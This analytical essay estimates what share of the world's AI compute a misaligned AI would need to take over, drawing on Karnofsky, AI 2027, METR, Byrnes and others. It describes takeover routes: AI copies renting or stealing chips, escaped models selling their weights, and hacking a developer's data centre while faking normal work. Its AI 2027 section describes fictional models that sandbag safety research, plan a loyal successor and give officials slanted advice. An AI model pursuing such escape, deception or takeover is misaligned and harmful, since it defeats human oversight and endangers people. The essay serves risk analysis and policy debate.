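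He did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single corporation. He pointed out that small groups often gain control of large ones. A company might take over a government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism boosted by the company's technology. He usually imagined that the company's own AI had taken over the company first.

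The market argument is strongest against a project that has to buy the compute it needs to take the lead. It is weaker when nobody foresees what compute will be worth, and it has little force against a system that already runs on its developer's chips, because somebody else has paid for them.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) also reaches the figure of one half, but its argument is based on economic growth. If all countries grow at the same exponential rate, their shares of world output stay the same. But AI that can do both mental and physical work might make growth accelerate, because output could be turned into more labour, which would produce more output. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the largest economy grows fastest and increases its lead over each of the others.

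Whether one economy can outgrow the rest depends on whether the rest trade with one another. An economy with 25% of world output falls behind if the other 75% trade, because together they form the larger economy. It can outgrow them only if it starts with more than half of world output. If they don't trade, it can pull away from each of them with a much smaller share. The same would apply to AI developers if having more compute also made their compute grow faster. A developer with a tenth of the world's compute could then pull away from rivals that each worked alone, but would fall behind if they pooled their efforts.

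Forethought's main doubt about a breakaway is that laggards can copy technology more cheaply than leaders can invent it. It thinks the leading country in AI would need a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Kokotajlo, however, thought research depended on a few exceptional people talking face to face, so he expected a coalition that shared AI research to be harder to form than a trading bloc. That obstacle matters less if progress depends mainly on compute, as Christiano believed.

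### How fast a small share would have to grow

None of these arguments rules out a takeover that begins with 1% of the world's AI compute and ends with more than half. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that a takeover needs at most control of over half of the world's economic output, since ordinary military force would probably suffice at that point. The system's odds indicate how long it would take to reach that point.

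Let *f* be the system's share. Its odds, *f*/(1−*f*), are its compute divided by everyone else's. At 1% the odds are 1 to 99, and at half they are 1 to 1. If the odds rise by a factor *r* each year, the system reaches half after

ln((1−*f*)/*f*) / ln *r* years.

The strategy-stealing assumption amounts to setting *r* to 1. Both sides then grow equally fast, so a 1% share stays at 1%. Each exception on Christiano's list that helps a system grow is a reason *r* might be higher.

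| Yearly factor *r* | From 0.02% to half | From 1% to half | From 10% to half | Growth needed if everyone else's compute triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 30 years | 16 years | 7.7 years | 4-fold a year |
| 2 | 12 years | 6.6 years | 3.2 years | 6-fold a year |
| 10 | 3.7 years | 2 years | 11 months | 30-fold a year |

These times are longer than the roughly five years OpenAI took to reach half of the world's compute in the earlier projection. That projection fixed the growth of the world total, so OpenAI's gains increasingly slowed everyone else's growth. Here, everyone else grows at a constant pace.

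**An *r* of 1.33** would not require unusual abilities. According to Epoch AI, it is roughly the ratio between OpenAI's growth and the world's, so a system would only have to be part of a very successful business. But to get from 1% to half, the business would have to keep its lead for 16 years. If everyone else's compute tripled every year, it would grow 43-million-fold in that time, and growth would slow long before then. The calculation is mainly useful for showing how slowly an ordinary commercial lead would raise a share from 1% to half.

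**An *r* of 2** would require the system to outgrow the fastest-growing developers for more than six years. If it started with one per cent of the compute running at the end of 2025, it would have about 160,000 H100e. After a year of sixfold growth it would have 960,000, which would cost about $17 billion a year to rent at $2 an hour each, slightly more than OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. After two years it would have 5.8 million, costing about $100 billion a year at the same price. Cheaper chips would reduce the bill, but the system would still need income that grew several-fold every year, and sellers willing to serve it ahead of other customers.

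The target is easier to reach if everyone else's compute grows more slowly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI development, projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until December 2027. If everyone else's compute grew at that rate, a holder that quadrupled its own every year would have an *r* of about 1.8 and go from 1% to half of the world's compute in eight years. For that to happen, chip production would have to limit its rivals' growth but not its own.

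**An *r* of 10** could not be reached by buying new chips. The system would need 4.8 million H100e after one year and 144 million after two. The world's total would also be 144 million after two years if it tripled each year from the end of 2025, so chipmakers would have to double the expected total to supply this one customer.

Taking over existing compute is quicker, because every chip the system gains is one its opponents lose. Even so, with an *r* of 10, its share would take two years to rise from 1% to 50%, reaching 9% after the first. It would have to break into data centres on a huge scale, gain control of several large owners or governments, or persuade them to hand over their chips. More efficient software could also raise its effective share by making each of its chips do more work.

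Forethought describes a company that would need even faster growth. The company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If its capital doubled every month, it would overtake the rest of the world in nine months. Forethought originally expected slower growth, with capital doubling about once a year soon after AI could do most human work. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow. Forethought later added a note to the article saying that the fast version is more plausible if AI first makes very rapid progress in software.

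### The shift that should come first

Outsiders could check a prediction that follows from this view. A system that started with 1% of the world's compute would have to reach 10%, about the share of a leading developer, and then keep growing until it had more than everyone else combined. With an *r* of 2, growing from 10% to that point would take more than three years, and during that time the system would be using a larger share than any developer used at the end of 2025.

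Recent shifts have been much slower, and outsiders could still measure them. Based on Epoch AI's ownership estimates, the five hyperscalers' combined odds rose by a factor of about 1.2 a year between early 2024 and late 2025. OpenAI's odds, measured against all chips sold, rose by a factor of about 1.5 in 2025. Neither change was a sign of a takeover, which points to a limit on the prediction. A developer whose products sell well could show the same growth in compute as one whose model is quietly steering its expansion.

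A very high *r* would remove most of the warning. At an *r* of 100, the system would go from 1% of the world's compute to half of it in a year. If public estimates of who used the world's compute came out five months late, the newest estimate available on the day the system reached half would show its share as about 13%.

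## The view that one leading developer's share is already enough

A misaligned system at a leading developer would already be running on about a tenth of the world's operational compute. If that is enough for a takeover, the system doesn't have to buy, rent or steal more chips, or reach half of the total. People who hold this view mostly compare the system with the humans who would have to stop it, and pay less attention to the other nine tenths of the compute.

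### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made that comparison in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He asked whether AI systems could win if they attacked people, leaving aside whether they would ever want to. He didn't assume superintelligence. In his scenario, each copy of the AI can do what a capable person can do working remotely from a computer, so the danger comes from the number of copies.

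His figures build on a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who used the human brain as a reference point to estimate how much compute a human-level system would need. Karnofsky adapted her estimates to a system built around 2036. His notes to the essay give the calculation:

1. Training the system takes 10^30 operations, about ten times as many as Cotra's central estimate of what would be available in 2036.
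2. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second, about a tenth of her central estimate.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time.

The compute that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the American armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could find ways to run more copies on each chip.

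The result is so large because he assumed that training takes vastly more compute than running a copy. If training took a hundredth of the compute he assumed and running a copy took the same amount as before, there would be 3 million copies. One commenter on the essay warned that Cotra's estimate of training compute could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and the essay doesn't narrow that range.

Karnofsky didn't say what share of the world's compute his developer would have, but his figures allow an estimate. Performing 10^30 operations in a year would take about 16 million H100e running nonstop at their theoretical peak. That equals all the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025 and is nine times OpenAI's fleet at the time. At $2 an hour per H100e, this would cost about $280 billion. If each copy needed as much compute as Karnofsky assumed, OpenAI's actual fleet could have run at most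 about 34 million human-level copies, had such a system existed. That is still more than ten times the size of the American armed forces, but less than 1% of the world's working-age population.

Another commenter asked whether the compute would still be available to run copies once training ended, since a developer that rents its chips might have spent its whole budget on the training run. The reply was that investors who had paid for a speculative project would surely pay the same amount again once it had worked, and that computing would keep getting cheaper. This seems right for a successful product. A third commenter raised a harder problem, which is that a system that has to keep learning might permanently need a large part of its training compute, leaving less for running copies.

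Even 300 million copies would be outnumbered if other developers' AI systems helped to defend people. Karnofsky responded to the idea of such a balance of power by arguing that AI systems with goals unlike ours might coordinate against us, whichever company ran them. In his view, the important comparison is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". A reader doubted this, because even a small difference between two systems' goals might make them rivals. The reply was that there is no clear answer, but that cooperation is reasonably likely among systems that developers built in very similar ways. If the systems don't cooperate, the symmetry argument applies again, and those running on a tenth of the compute would face those running on the other nine tenths.

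Karnofsky accepted that people could shut down the few places where most of the servers are, so his AI systems also need an "AI headquarters", a place where they can work safely. He described several ways to get one. Human allies might rent servers and property for the systems. The systems might already control enough military equipment to defend some territory, or they might make a deal with a government. Or they might exploit security holes in their own developer's servers and fake the outward signs of normal work, so that the company's data centre becomes the headquarters. Only this last route lets the systems avoid acquiring anything. The essay therefore better supports the claim that a developer's compute is enough to start a takeover than the claim that the systems would never need more.

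### The compute forecast for 2027

In April 2025, Romeo Dean predicted in AI 2027's compute forecast that the leading developer's share of the world's AI compute would rise from between 5 and 10% to between 15 and 20% by the end of 2027, when the world would have 100 million H100e. He used OpenAI as his example of the leading developer.

The forecast has held up well so far. Dean projected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated sales of about 20 million. He put the leading company's share at 9% around then, which matches OpenAI's share of all chips sold. His projection that the company would need about 10 gigawatts by December 2027 is also close to OpenAI's own plans. According to Epoch AI, reaching 12 gigawatts by then would take growth of 2.5 times a year, which is slower than OpenAI grew from 2023 to 2025.

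Dean also estimated how the company would divide its compute:

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 35% |
| Running AI research agents | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

These percentages are much less certain than the totals. Dean called them a best guess, and the figures for 2027 assume that AI has taken over most of the company's research.

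The agents that do this research run on about 1 million H100e, or 1% of the world's compute. The company doesn't run more of them because it is already short of compute for testing their ideas. Experiments use almost six times as much compute as the agents. Together they use 41% of the company's fleet, or 6 to 8% of the world's compute. A system would need compute for both to improve itself at the pace in the forecast.

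In the accompanying story, the company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed in September 2027, equivalent to 15 million people thinking at normal speed. If the company devoted its whole fleet to running copies, at the same rate, that would rise to 250 million, close to Karnofsky's 300 million. The agreement is weak evidence because both numbers depend on guesses about how much compute a system of that ability would use.

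### When people lose control in the story

*AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), the scenario that the forecast supports, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By August 2027 OpenBrain uses 20% of the world's AI compute, and China's national project has 10%. The White House draws up a plan to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American rivals, which would raise its share to 50%. A government could thus hand a misaligned system the half of the world's compute that others think it would need. In the ending where the race with China continues, OpenBrain's system takes over without this transfer.

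In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's model at that point, Agent-4, knows that it is misaligned. It does not try to escape from its data centre, because the company will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor, as long as it appears trustworthy. Agent-4 plans to make that successor loyal to itself.

Researchers find that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. A memo leaks to the press, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, mainly because the Chinese project is only two months behind.

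Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, and by December members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are consulting it for hours every day. Agent-5 slants its advice, trades favours and mostly obeys the rules. *AI 2027* argues that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control. By then, output is growing very fast and new products are appearing everywhere. But people see a boom and a friendlier political climate, and nothing that looks like an attack.

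The physical expansion comes afterwards. In 2028 the United States and China set up special zones for robot factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year. The system openly attacks with biological weapons in mid-2030, about two and a half years after people lost their last real chance to prevent it. By then it has far more than its original share of the world's resources, but governments and investors gave it the additional resources willingly.

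A fifth of the world's compute is therefore not a decisive advantage even in this story. In December 2027 Agent-5 could try a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still switch it off. Its compute is enough, though, for it to do work so valuable that nobody wants to switch it off.

In the story, Agent-5 also doesn't have to fight its most dangerous opponent, because China's leading system is misaligned too and makes a deal with it. Karnofsky relied on similar cooperation. Neither account shows that a system with a tenth or a fifth of the world's compute could beat rivals whose AI was equally capable and aligned.

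### What the authors have said since

The authors revised the timing several times in notes they added to *AI 2027* during 2025. In July they said their updated forecast put the median date for a superhuman coder, the first major milestone in the story, a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In November they explained that when they published the scenario, 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates had been somewhat later. In December they corrected a mistaken graph and noted that Eli Lifland's median for the coder had been 2030 all along.

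A later start doesn't weaken the argument about share, and might strengthen it if leading developers keep growing faster than the world total. Slower AI progress after the start would matter more. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything within one year. The authors thought this could plausibly take up to five times as long. Over five years, rivals would have more time to catch up, and the oversight committee would have many more chances to change its vote.

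The assumption that one company dominates also looks less plausible now. In the earlier scenario, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it. The AI Futures Project published another scenario in early 2026, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, because several companies now seemed to be competing for the lead. In it, two American rivals are only one month behind. The leader, with a tenth of the world's compute, therefore faces rivals running similar models on similar fleets, and much more depends on whether those models would help to stop it.

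### Desk work, factories and rivals

The AI copies Karnofsky describes do desk work, and most desk work gives no one power until it is put to use in the physical world. A new drug needs clinical trials and regulatory approval, and typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach patients. New energy technologies can take decades. Weapons need prototypes, parts and test ranges. The first developer's monopoly on human-level AI might last only six months to two years, so even if hundreds of millions of virtual researchers produced a vast number of designs, the developer could lose its lead before anyone had built much.

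Somebody would also have to organise the copies. A company that suddenly gained a million employees would need managers, job descriptions and a way to stop people from duplicating each other's work. Other AI systems could do the managing, but they couldn't remove every bottleneck. In *AI 2027*, a workforce equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed, speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only fourfold. The number of copies can therefore greatly overstate what they would achieve.

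Some work avoids these delays. Software can reach its users within weeks, and a developer with valuable inventions could borrow against them before it had any products to sell. Industry may also be much more automated by 2036, which would shorten the time between designing a product and manufacturing it. In AI 2027, governments waive regulations in the special zones, and Agent-5 directs human construction workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By then, however, Agent-5 has already gained control through advice and office politics, without needing factories.

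Rivals could make a takeover harder or easier. A government that expected to lose its security within a year might sabotage the leading developer or bomb its data centres. In the story, the American government launches cyberattacks on the Chinese project, and the Pentagon prepares plans for physical strikes. A developer's fleet is an easy target because much of it is on a few large, well-known campuses. But fear of a rival also persuades the oversight committee to keep Agent-4 running and the generals to put its successor in charge of weapons. A frightened government might also build fortified sites for its AI, with their own power supply and an isolated staff. Such a site would closely resemble the headquarters that Karnofsky's systems have to find for themselves.

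The objection about factories is convincing against a system that tries to outproduce humanity within a year or two, but much weaker against one that gains the trust of people who already control factories and armies. There is little evidence for that second path, though. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people, which can show that a story is coherent but not how likely it is.

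### Chips that are busy

A developer's chips are already in use, so a system would have to divert them to its own plans. Epoch AI's estimates of developers' compute include research, training and inference, so a system at a leading developer could use at most a tenth of the world's compute, and it would normally direct much less.

If OpenAI used 3% of its fleet to run research agents in 2025, as Dean guessed, those agents had about 50,000 H100e at the end of the year, or 0.3% of the world's operational compute. Epoch AI notes that a developer may not control the chips that other companies use to offer its models. The system might have to break into those companies too to use their chips.

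One reply is that customers' share of the leading company's compute shrinks as AI takes over research. In the forecast, it falls from 33% to 13% in three years because the company keeps its best models to itself and uses them to speed up its own work. Another reply is that a system may not need to divert any compute. Agent-4 is assigned to design its successor, and Agent-5 to advise the company and the government. Both pursue their own goals by doing these jobs dishonestly, so they can already use all the compute the jobs require.

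The second reply is stronger but covers fewer cases, because it applies only to systems whose jobs give them influence over research, security or policy. A model used to answer homework questions gains little from the million chips it runs on, however many copies are running. On this view, the share that matters is the part of the developer's fleet doing work through which the system could gain control. In 2025 that was probably a small fraction of the developer's tenth of the world's AI compute, and in the forecast for late 2027 it is nearly half of the developer's fifth.

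### No unusual purchase, power draw or account

If this view is right, a takeover could leave no trace in the markets for chips, electricity or cloud computing, because the developer openly arranged and paid for everything the system uses. In the forecast, the leading company draws about 10 of the 60 gigawatts that AI uses worldwide at the end of 2027, roughly what OpenAI was already planning for. An outsider with perfect records of sales, power and billing would see a company growing quickly, as it had said it would.

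Such growth isn't evidence for this view, and it can't reassure anyone who holds it. The prediction would fail if a misaligned system that could use a leading developer's full fleet still sought chips elsewhere, as Karnofsky's systems do when they persuade human allies to rent servers for them. In AI 2027, the warnings come from the company's own safety tests, and the public learns of them only through a leaked memo. The publicly visible factories are built the following year, with government approval.

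## The view that a very small share could be enough

Ten thousand H100e was about 0.06% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. People who think such a small share could be dangerous have different reasons, any of which could be right even if the others are wrong. Some expect rogue copies of an AI to earn money and rent more chips until nobody can get rid of them. Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a side with skill and local allies can defeat a far larger enemy. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, expects a future kind of AI to need so little hardware that shares of compute would hardly matter.

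### Copies that pay their own rent

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, examined growth from a small start. In this scenario, AI agents escape human control, make money and use it to run more copies of themselves. METR treated a population with more than 10,000 H100e as dangerous, but reported disagreement about how likely this was and gave the threat lower priority.

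A few months earlier, Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, had argued that much depends on whether a copy can earn more than its chips cost. If a chip costs $1 an hour and a copy can reliably earn more than that, copies can multiply exponentially. Segerie expected their number to level off eventually, but thought that by then the agents might be as hard to eradicate as an endemic virus.

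How fast the copies could multiply depends heavily on their profit margin. If each copy paid its rent a month ahead and earned 10% more than the rent, ten copies could pay for an eleventh every month, and the population would triple in a year. But the world's AI compute also tripled in 2025, so the copies' share of it would have stayed the same. With a 50% margin, the population would grow 130-fold in a year, and the copies would go from 16 chips to 10,000 in about 16 months.

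Margins like that would be hard to keep. One reader of Segerie's post pointed out that if an AI agent can pay for itself, companies will rent chips and run such agents until falling prices for the agents' work or rising chip prices eliminate the profit. Rogue agents that sold honest work would face the same competition. Crime might stay more profitable for longer, though rogue agents would still have to compete with human criminals using similar models.

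At $2 an hour, 10,000 H100e cost about $175 million a year to rent, or $480,000 a day. If prices are 30% higher, as reports from 2026 suggest, they cost nearly $230 million a year. That is little more than 1% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, but a fugitive AI would have to earn it every year without being caught. Renting as much compute as OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost about $30 billion a year, so a criminal business that could pay for METR's threshold would still have far less compute than a leading developer.

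### Surviving and catching up

The main objection to Segerie was that rogue agents would be too poor to matter. They would operate on the fringes of society and constantly have to evade people trying to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading developers improved their models, with far less compute. If they grew enough to spend large amounts of money, they would also have to fool the police. The critic thought superintelligent systems could manage all this but systems of roughly human ability probably couldn't. The critic was much more worried about the millions of other models, possibly also misaligned, that would meanwhile be doing sensitive work people had given them.

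The critic added that researchers had introduced self-replication mainly as a benchmark, because it is easier to measure than most dangerous abilities and tends to accompany them. A model that can't replicate itself probably can't do worse things either, so the test can be useful even if replication is an unlikely route to a takeover.

Some respondents disputed the premise that rogue agents would have less compute than developers. One suggested that agents good enough at hacking might have more, because developers try to stay within the law. Another said the agents could steal the developers' improved models instead of making their own. Both arguments assume very strong hacking skills, and an agent with such skills may not need to start small.

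A more modest reply was that if governments slowed AI development, rogue agents could catch up because they wouldn't obey the slowdown. The critic answered that governments able to coordinate a slowdown could also cut off most of the rogues' chips. The other participant agreed that this would reduce the risk, but guessed that powerful AI systems at large might still make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. That worry seems reasonable, though the 20% was only an illustration.

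Another participant defended a narrower claim, that rogue AIs of about human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. They could split into dozens or hundreds of independent groups, and states have often failed to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks organised this way. But the participant declined to claim that rogue AIs could get 5% of all GPUs (the chips Nvidia sells for AI and gaming), or as many as a well-funded company. The AIs' position would probably get worse as suppliers became more careful with newer chips. The participant also did not think the ability to survive was enough to make a takeover likely.

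The AI population would also need a minimum amount of compute to survive. In the same discussion, someone roughly estimated the hardware needed for a model with 10 trillion weights, spread across 160 H100s. Each installation of that size could answer many requests at once, but METR's 10,000 H100e would be enough for only about 60 installations. If the groups had to be independent, each would need at least one installation, and the loss of a few dozen sites could end the population.

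### What an escaped model is worth

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, argued that most of a rogue system's wealth would not be in chips or cash. In their example, a company, Alpha, spends a trillion dollars to create Alice, an AI with general abilities. Alice copies itself onto the internet and tries to outcompete Alpha, which starts with 100 to a million times as many resources.

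Xu and Shulman compared Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. Even if the employee's money doubled relative to the fund's every year, it would take 13 years to catch up. One reader calculated that with ordinary returns, 10% a year against the fund's 5%, it would take almost two centuries. But the employee also knows the fund's secret trading strategies, and Xu and Shulman suggested that this knowledge might make the employee's share closer to 10% of the fund's value than to 0.01%.

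Alice's equivalent of the trading strategies is its own weights, which it could sell to Alpha's rival Beta. Xu and Shulman assumed that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times its training cost, that competition would halve the profits, and that Beta would win between 10% and 50% of the market. They concluded that Beta should be willing to pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion, though their assumptions actually give an upper figure of $750 billion. Even $50 billion would rent 2.9 million H100e for a year at $2 an hour, much more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

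The price is doubtful for other reasons too. A commenter pointed out that two competitors can undercut each other until hardly any profit is left, and Xu replied that he wasn't sure how this would play out. Beta might also copy the weights and refuse to pay, since Alice, as a fugitive, couldn't easily sue. If the sale did go through, Alice would have money and would also be running on Beta's chips. It would have gone from almost no compute to working inside a large developer, and its prospects would depend on whether a large developer's share of compute is enough for a takeover.

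Xu and Shulman had reasoned that, with so large a gap, Alpha could stay ahead even with a heavy "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to make its own copy of Alice do what Alpha wants. Donald Hobson objected that resources aren't a fixed quantity that each side owns and slowly reinvests. Someone can steal or sabotage them, or trick their owner into using them for the other side. In his example, an AI could send the American military one well-crafted message that made commanders fire their nuclear weapons where the AI wanted.

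Hobson's point is sound, but his example assumes an AI that can manipulate people almost at will. Kokotajlo agreed and added that the fugitive might have a more ordinary advantage, because the copy of Alice still at Alpha might refuse to help or quietly undermine Alpha's plans. Perhaps no amount of money could make that copy fully cooperative. Alpha would then own far more chips than the fugitive but be unable to use them well. But Kokotajlo also noted that Alpha might be better able to call in government strikes.

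### A few hundred soldiers against an empire

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that resources don't reliably predict who wins. He had heard people claim that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over, and he offered three conquerors from the early sixteenth century as counterexamples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, could field. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire with a similarly small force. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had taken key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

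All three had some technological advantage, but Kokotajlo didn't think it was overwhelming. He attributed much of their success to experience and cunning. They knew when they could break a promise, which outrages people would tolerate and how to win allies. By analogy, an AI might only need to be somewhat better than its opponents at strategy and diplomacy. He imagined a war in which only one human side had AI advisers, and those advisers ended up as the real rulers.

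The best-known reply was that disease was mostly responsible for the conquests. A textbook account, Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, supports part of this. According to the book, smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán in 1521, and the epidemic was as important to the city's fall as military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo answered that disease hadn't helped Afonso. He also argued that even if it had reduced the Aztecs' and Incas' strength by 90%, the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered. A reduction of that size would change odds of 1,000 to 1 against a force to 100 to 1.

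That calculation assumes a society that loses 90% of its people keeps 10% of its strength. Critics thought it might keep far less, because its chain of command would collapse. Kokotajlo first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories of the conquests. Critics also made the good point that Afonso mostly captured trading ports and didn't conquer whole civilisations.

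The conquerors' local allies are a bigger problem for estimating the required share from these stories. Pizarro ambushed and captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa while an army of about 40,000 was stationed nearby. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, the Spaniards then formed alliances on the way to the capital, Cuzco, by exploiting conflicts within the empire. Another reader of Kokotajlo's essay gave the example of Robert Clive, who won the Battle of Plassey for the East India Company after the commander of the opposing army changed sides with many of his troops. In these cases a small group won with the help of a large coalition. An AI that did the same might need very few chips of its own, but it would need a lot of help from people who had soldiers, money or chips.

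The essay also doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, because Kokotajlo chose three conquerors who had won. He argued that three from one small region in one generation were too many for coincidence, though he also worried that they might have been lucky. One reader mentioned Japan, which faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s and modernised instead of falling. The conquistadors faced opponents who had never seen horses or guns, while an AI with a small share of the world's compute would probably face people who had AI too.

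### A mind on a gaming chip

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects that advantage to be much larger than anything the conquistadors had. He thinks human-level general intelligence will come from a new approach that works more like the human brain, and never from large language models, the technology behind current chatbots. Once researchers find this approach, about one consumer gaming chip might be enough to train and run a system with human-level ability and speed. He expects the new approach to need one-thousandth of the training compute that developers spent on language models in 2022.

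Byrnes's argument starts from the human brain, which already does everything an AGI would have to do. His *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives 10^14 operations per second as a generous upper limit on the compute needed to run one, close to what Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card can perform. Holden Karnofsky assumed that running the system would take the same amount of compute, but that training it would take so much that only a giant developer could have done it.

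An H100's peak performance is about twenty times Byrnes's limit. By that measure, all the AI compute running at the end of 2025 could have supported about 320 million human-level minds, and METR's 10,000 H100e could support about 200,000. This fits Byrnes's expectation that there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such minds. He also expects tens of thousands of actors to be able to train such a system from scratch, which would make it much less useful for governments to know what the giant data centres are doing.

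AIs that need very little compute wouldn't by themselves give anyone a decisive advantage, because if everybody had the new method, the owners of the other 99.9% of chips could run far more of them. Byrnes's argument that a takeover is possible therefore depends on speed. He guesses that getting from a system that seems irrelevant to one far beyond human ability might take no more than 30 person-years of research, spread over zero to two years. AI 2027 has millions of person-years of research in that gap.

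The first such system would find many opportunities that no human or weaker AI had been able to exploit. Byrnes calls these "free energy", and they include poorly secured chips and people who are easy to persuade. Each chip the system stole would make it better at stealing more. He thinks a much more capable system would find plenty left even if weaker AIs had spent years exploiting what they could. Its initial share of compute would hardly matter, because that share would grow before anyone could respond.

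The brain shows that an efficient design is possible, but not that researchers will find it soon or that it would suit existing chips. One commenter objected that brains and GPUs work very differently. Few of a brain's connections are active at any moment, and GPUs handle such sparse activity inefficiently. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* predicts that human-level AI will need roughly as much training compute as GPT-4, partly because GPUs are 100 to 1,000 times slower at moving data than at arithmetic. It estimates that a brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 operations in its first 30 years. Ten thousand H100e running at half their peak could perform 10^25 operations in about 12 days. So this estimate rules out a single gaming card, but not a fairly small share of the world's chips.

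Others accept that human-level AI will eventually run on modest hardware but think the first systems will barely reach that level on the world's largest clusters. They expect large developers to have had such systems for a while before a small group could build one. Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that someone could have made years earlier, though he offers wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin as exceptions. His scenario depends on the leap being both sudden and very large, and there is no direct evidence for either.

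### The 16-chip limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the smallest number in this debate, 16 H100e. It is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, buying 10,000 would cost a little over $300 million, excluding buildings and power, which is less than the cost of renting them for two years.

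Sixteen H100e was one millionth of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025. The limit is meant to help inspectors enforce the agreement's rules on training, and it doesn't imply that MIRI thinks a millionth is enough for a takeover. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Inspectors can enforce those rules only if they know where the chips are, so they need a limit on how many chips can be kept in one place without monitoring.

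At half their peak speed, 16 chips would take roughly a week or two to perform 10^22 operations, the threshold for monitoring a training run, and two to four years to perform 10^24, the threshold for banning one. The exact times depend on the precision of the arithmetic. A hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore break the monitoring rule quickly, but it would need years to break the ban.

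An estimate of what a takeover needs should be about as likely to be too high as too low. A safety limit should err on the low side, because a limit that is too strict leads to inspections of some harmless researchers, while in MIRI's view everyone may die if it is too loose. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI using present methods. Scher and colleagues say they chose conservative training thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

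The limit is also a number of chips rather than a share, so it would stay the same if the world's compute tripled. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They would also ban much research into better algorithms, because steady progress would otherwise make any fixed limit too loose.

One reader thought a limit of 16 H100s was too strict. The reader calculated that 16 would need nearly 2,000 years to repeat the largest training run of the time, and that run hadn't caused a catastrophe. The reader suggested allowing about 64, which would still be less than a hundredth of METR's threshold.

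### From 16 H100e to a tenth of the world

The table converts the proposed figures to a common scale, using a world total of 16 million H100e and a rent of $2 an hour. The fourth column shows how many human-level minds each amount could run at Byrnes's upper limit of 10^14 operations per second.

| Compute | Share of the world's operational compute | Yearly rent | Minds at Byrnes's limit | What the figure stands for |
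|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 0.0001% | $280,000 | 320 | The most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities |
| 10,000 H100e | 0.06% | $175 million | 200,000 | The scale above which METR considers a rogue population dangerous |
| 800,000 H100e | 5% | $14 billion | 16 million | The share that a defender of the rogue replication threat declined to predict |
| 1.6 million H100e | 10% | $28 billion | 32 million | About what one leading developer used at the end of 2025 |

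The 5% row is approximate because the defender was talking about all GPUs, including gaming cards, rather than AI compute. Byrnes's single chip is too small a share to include in the table. At his upper limit, one mind needs a twentieth of an H100e, which would cost less than $900 a year to rent.

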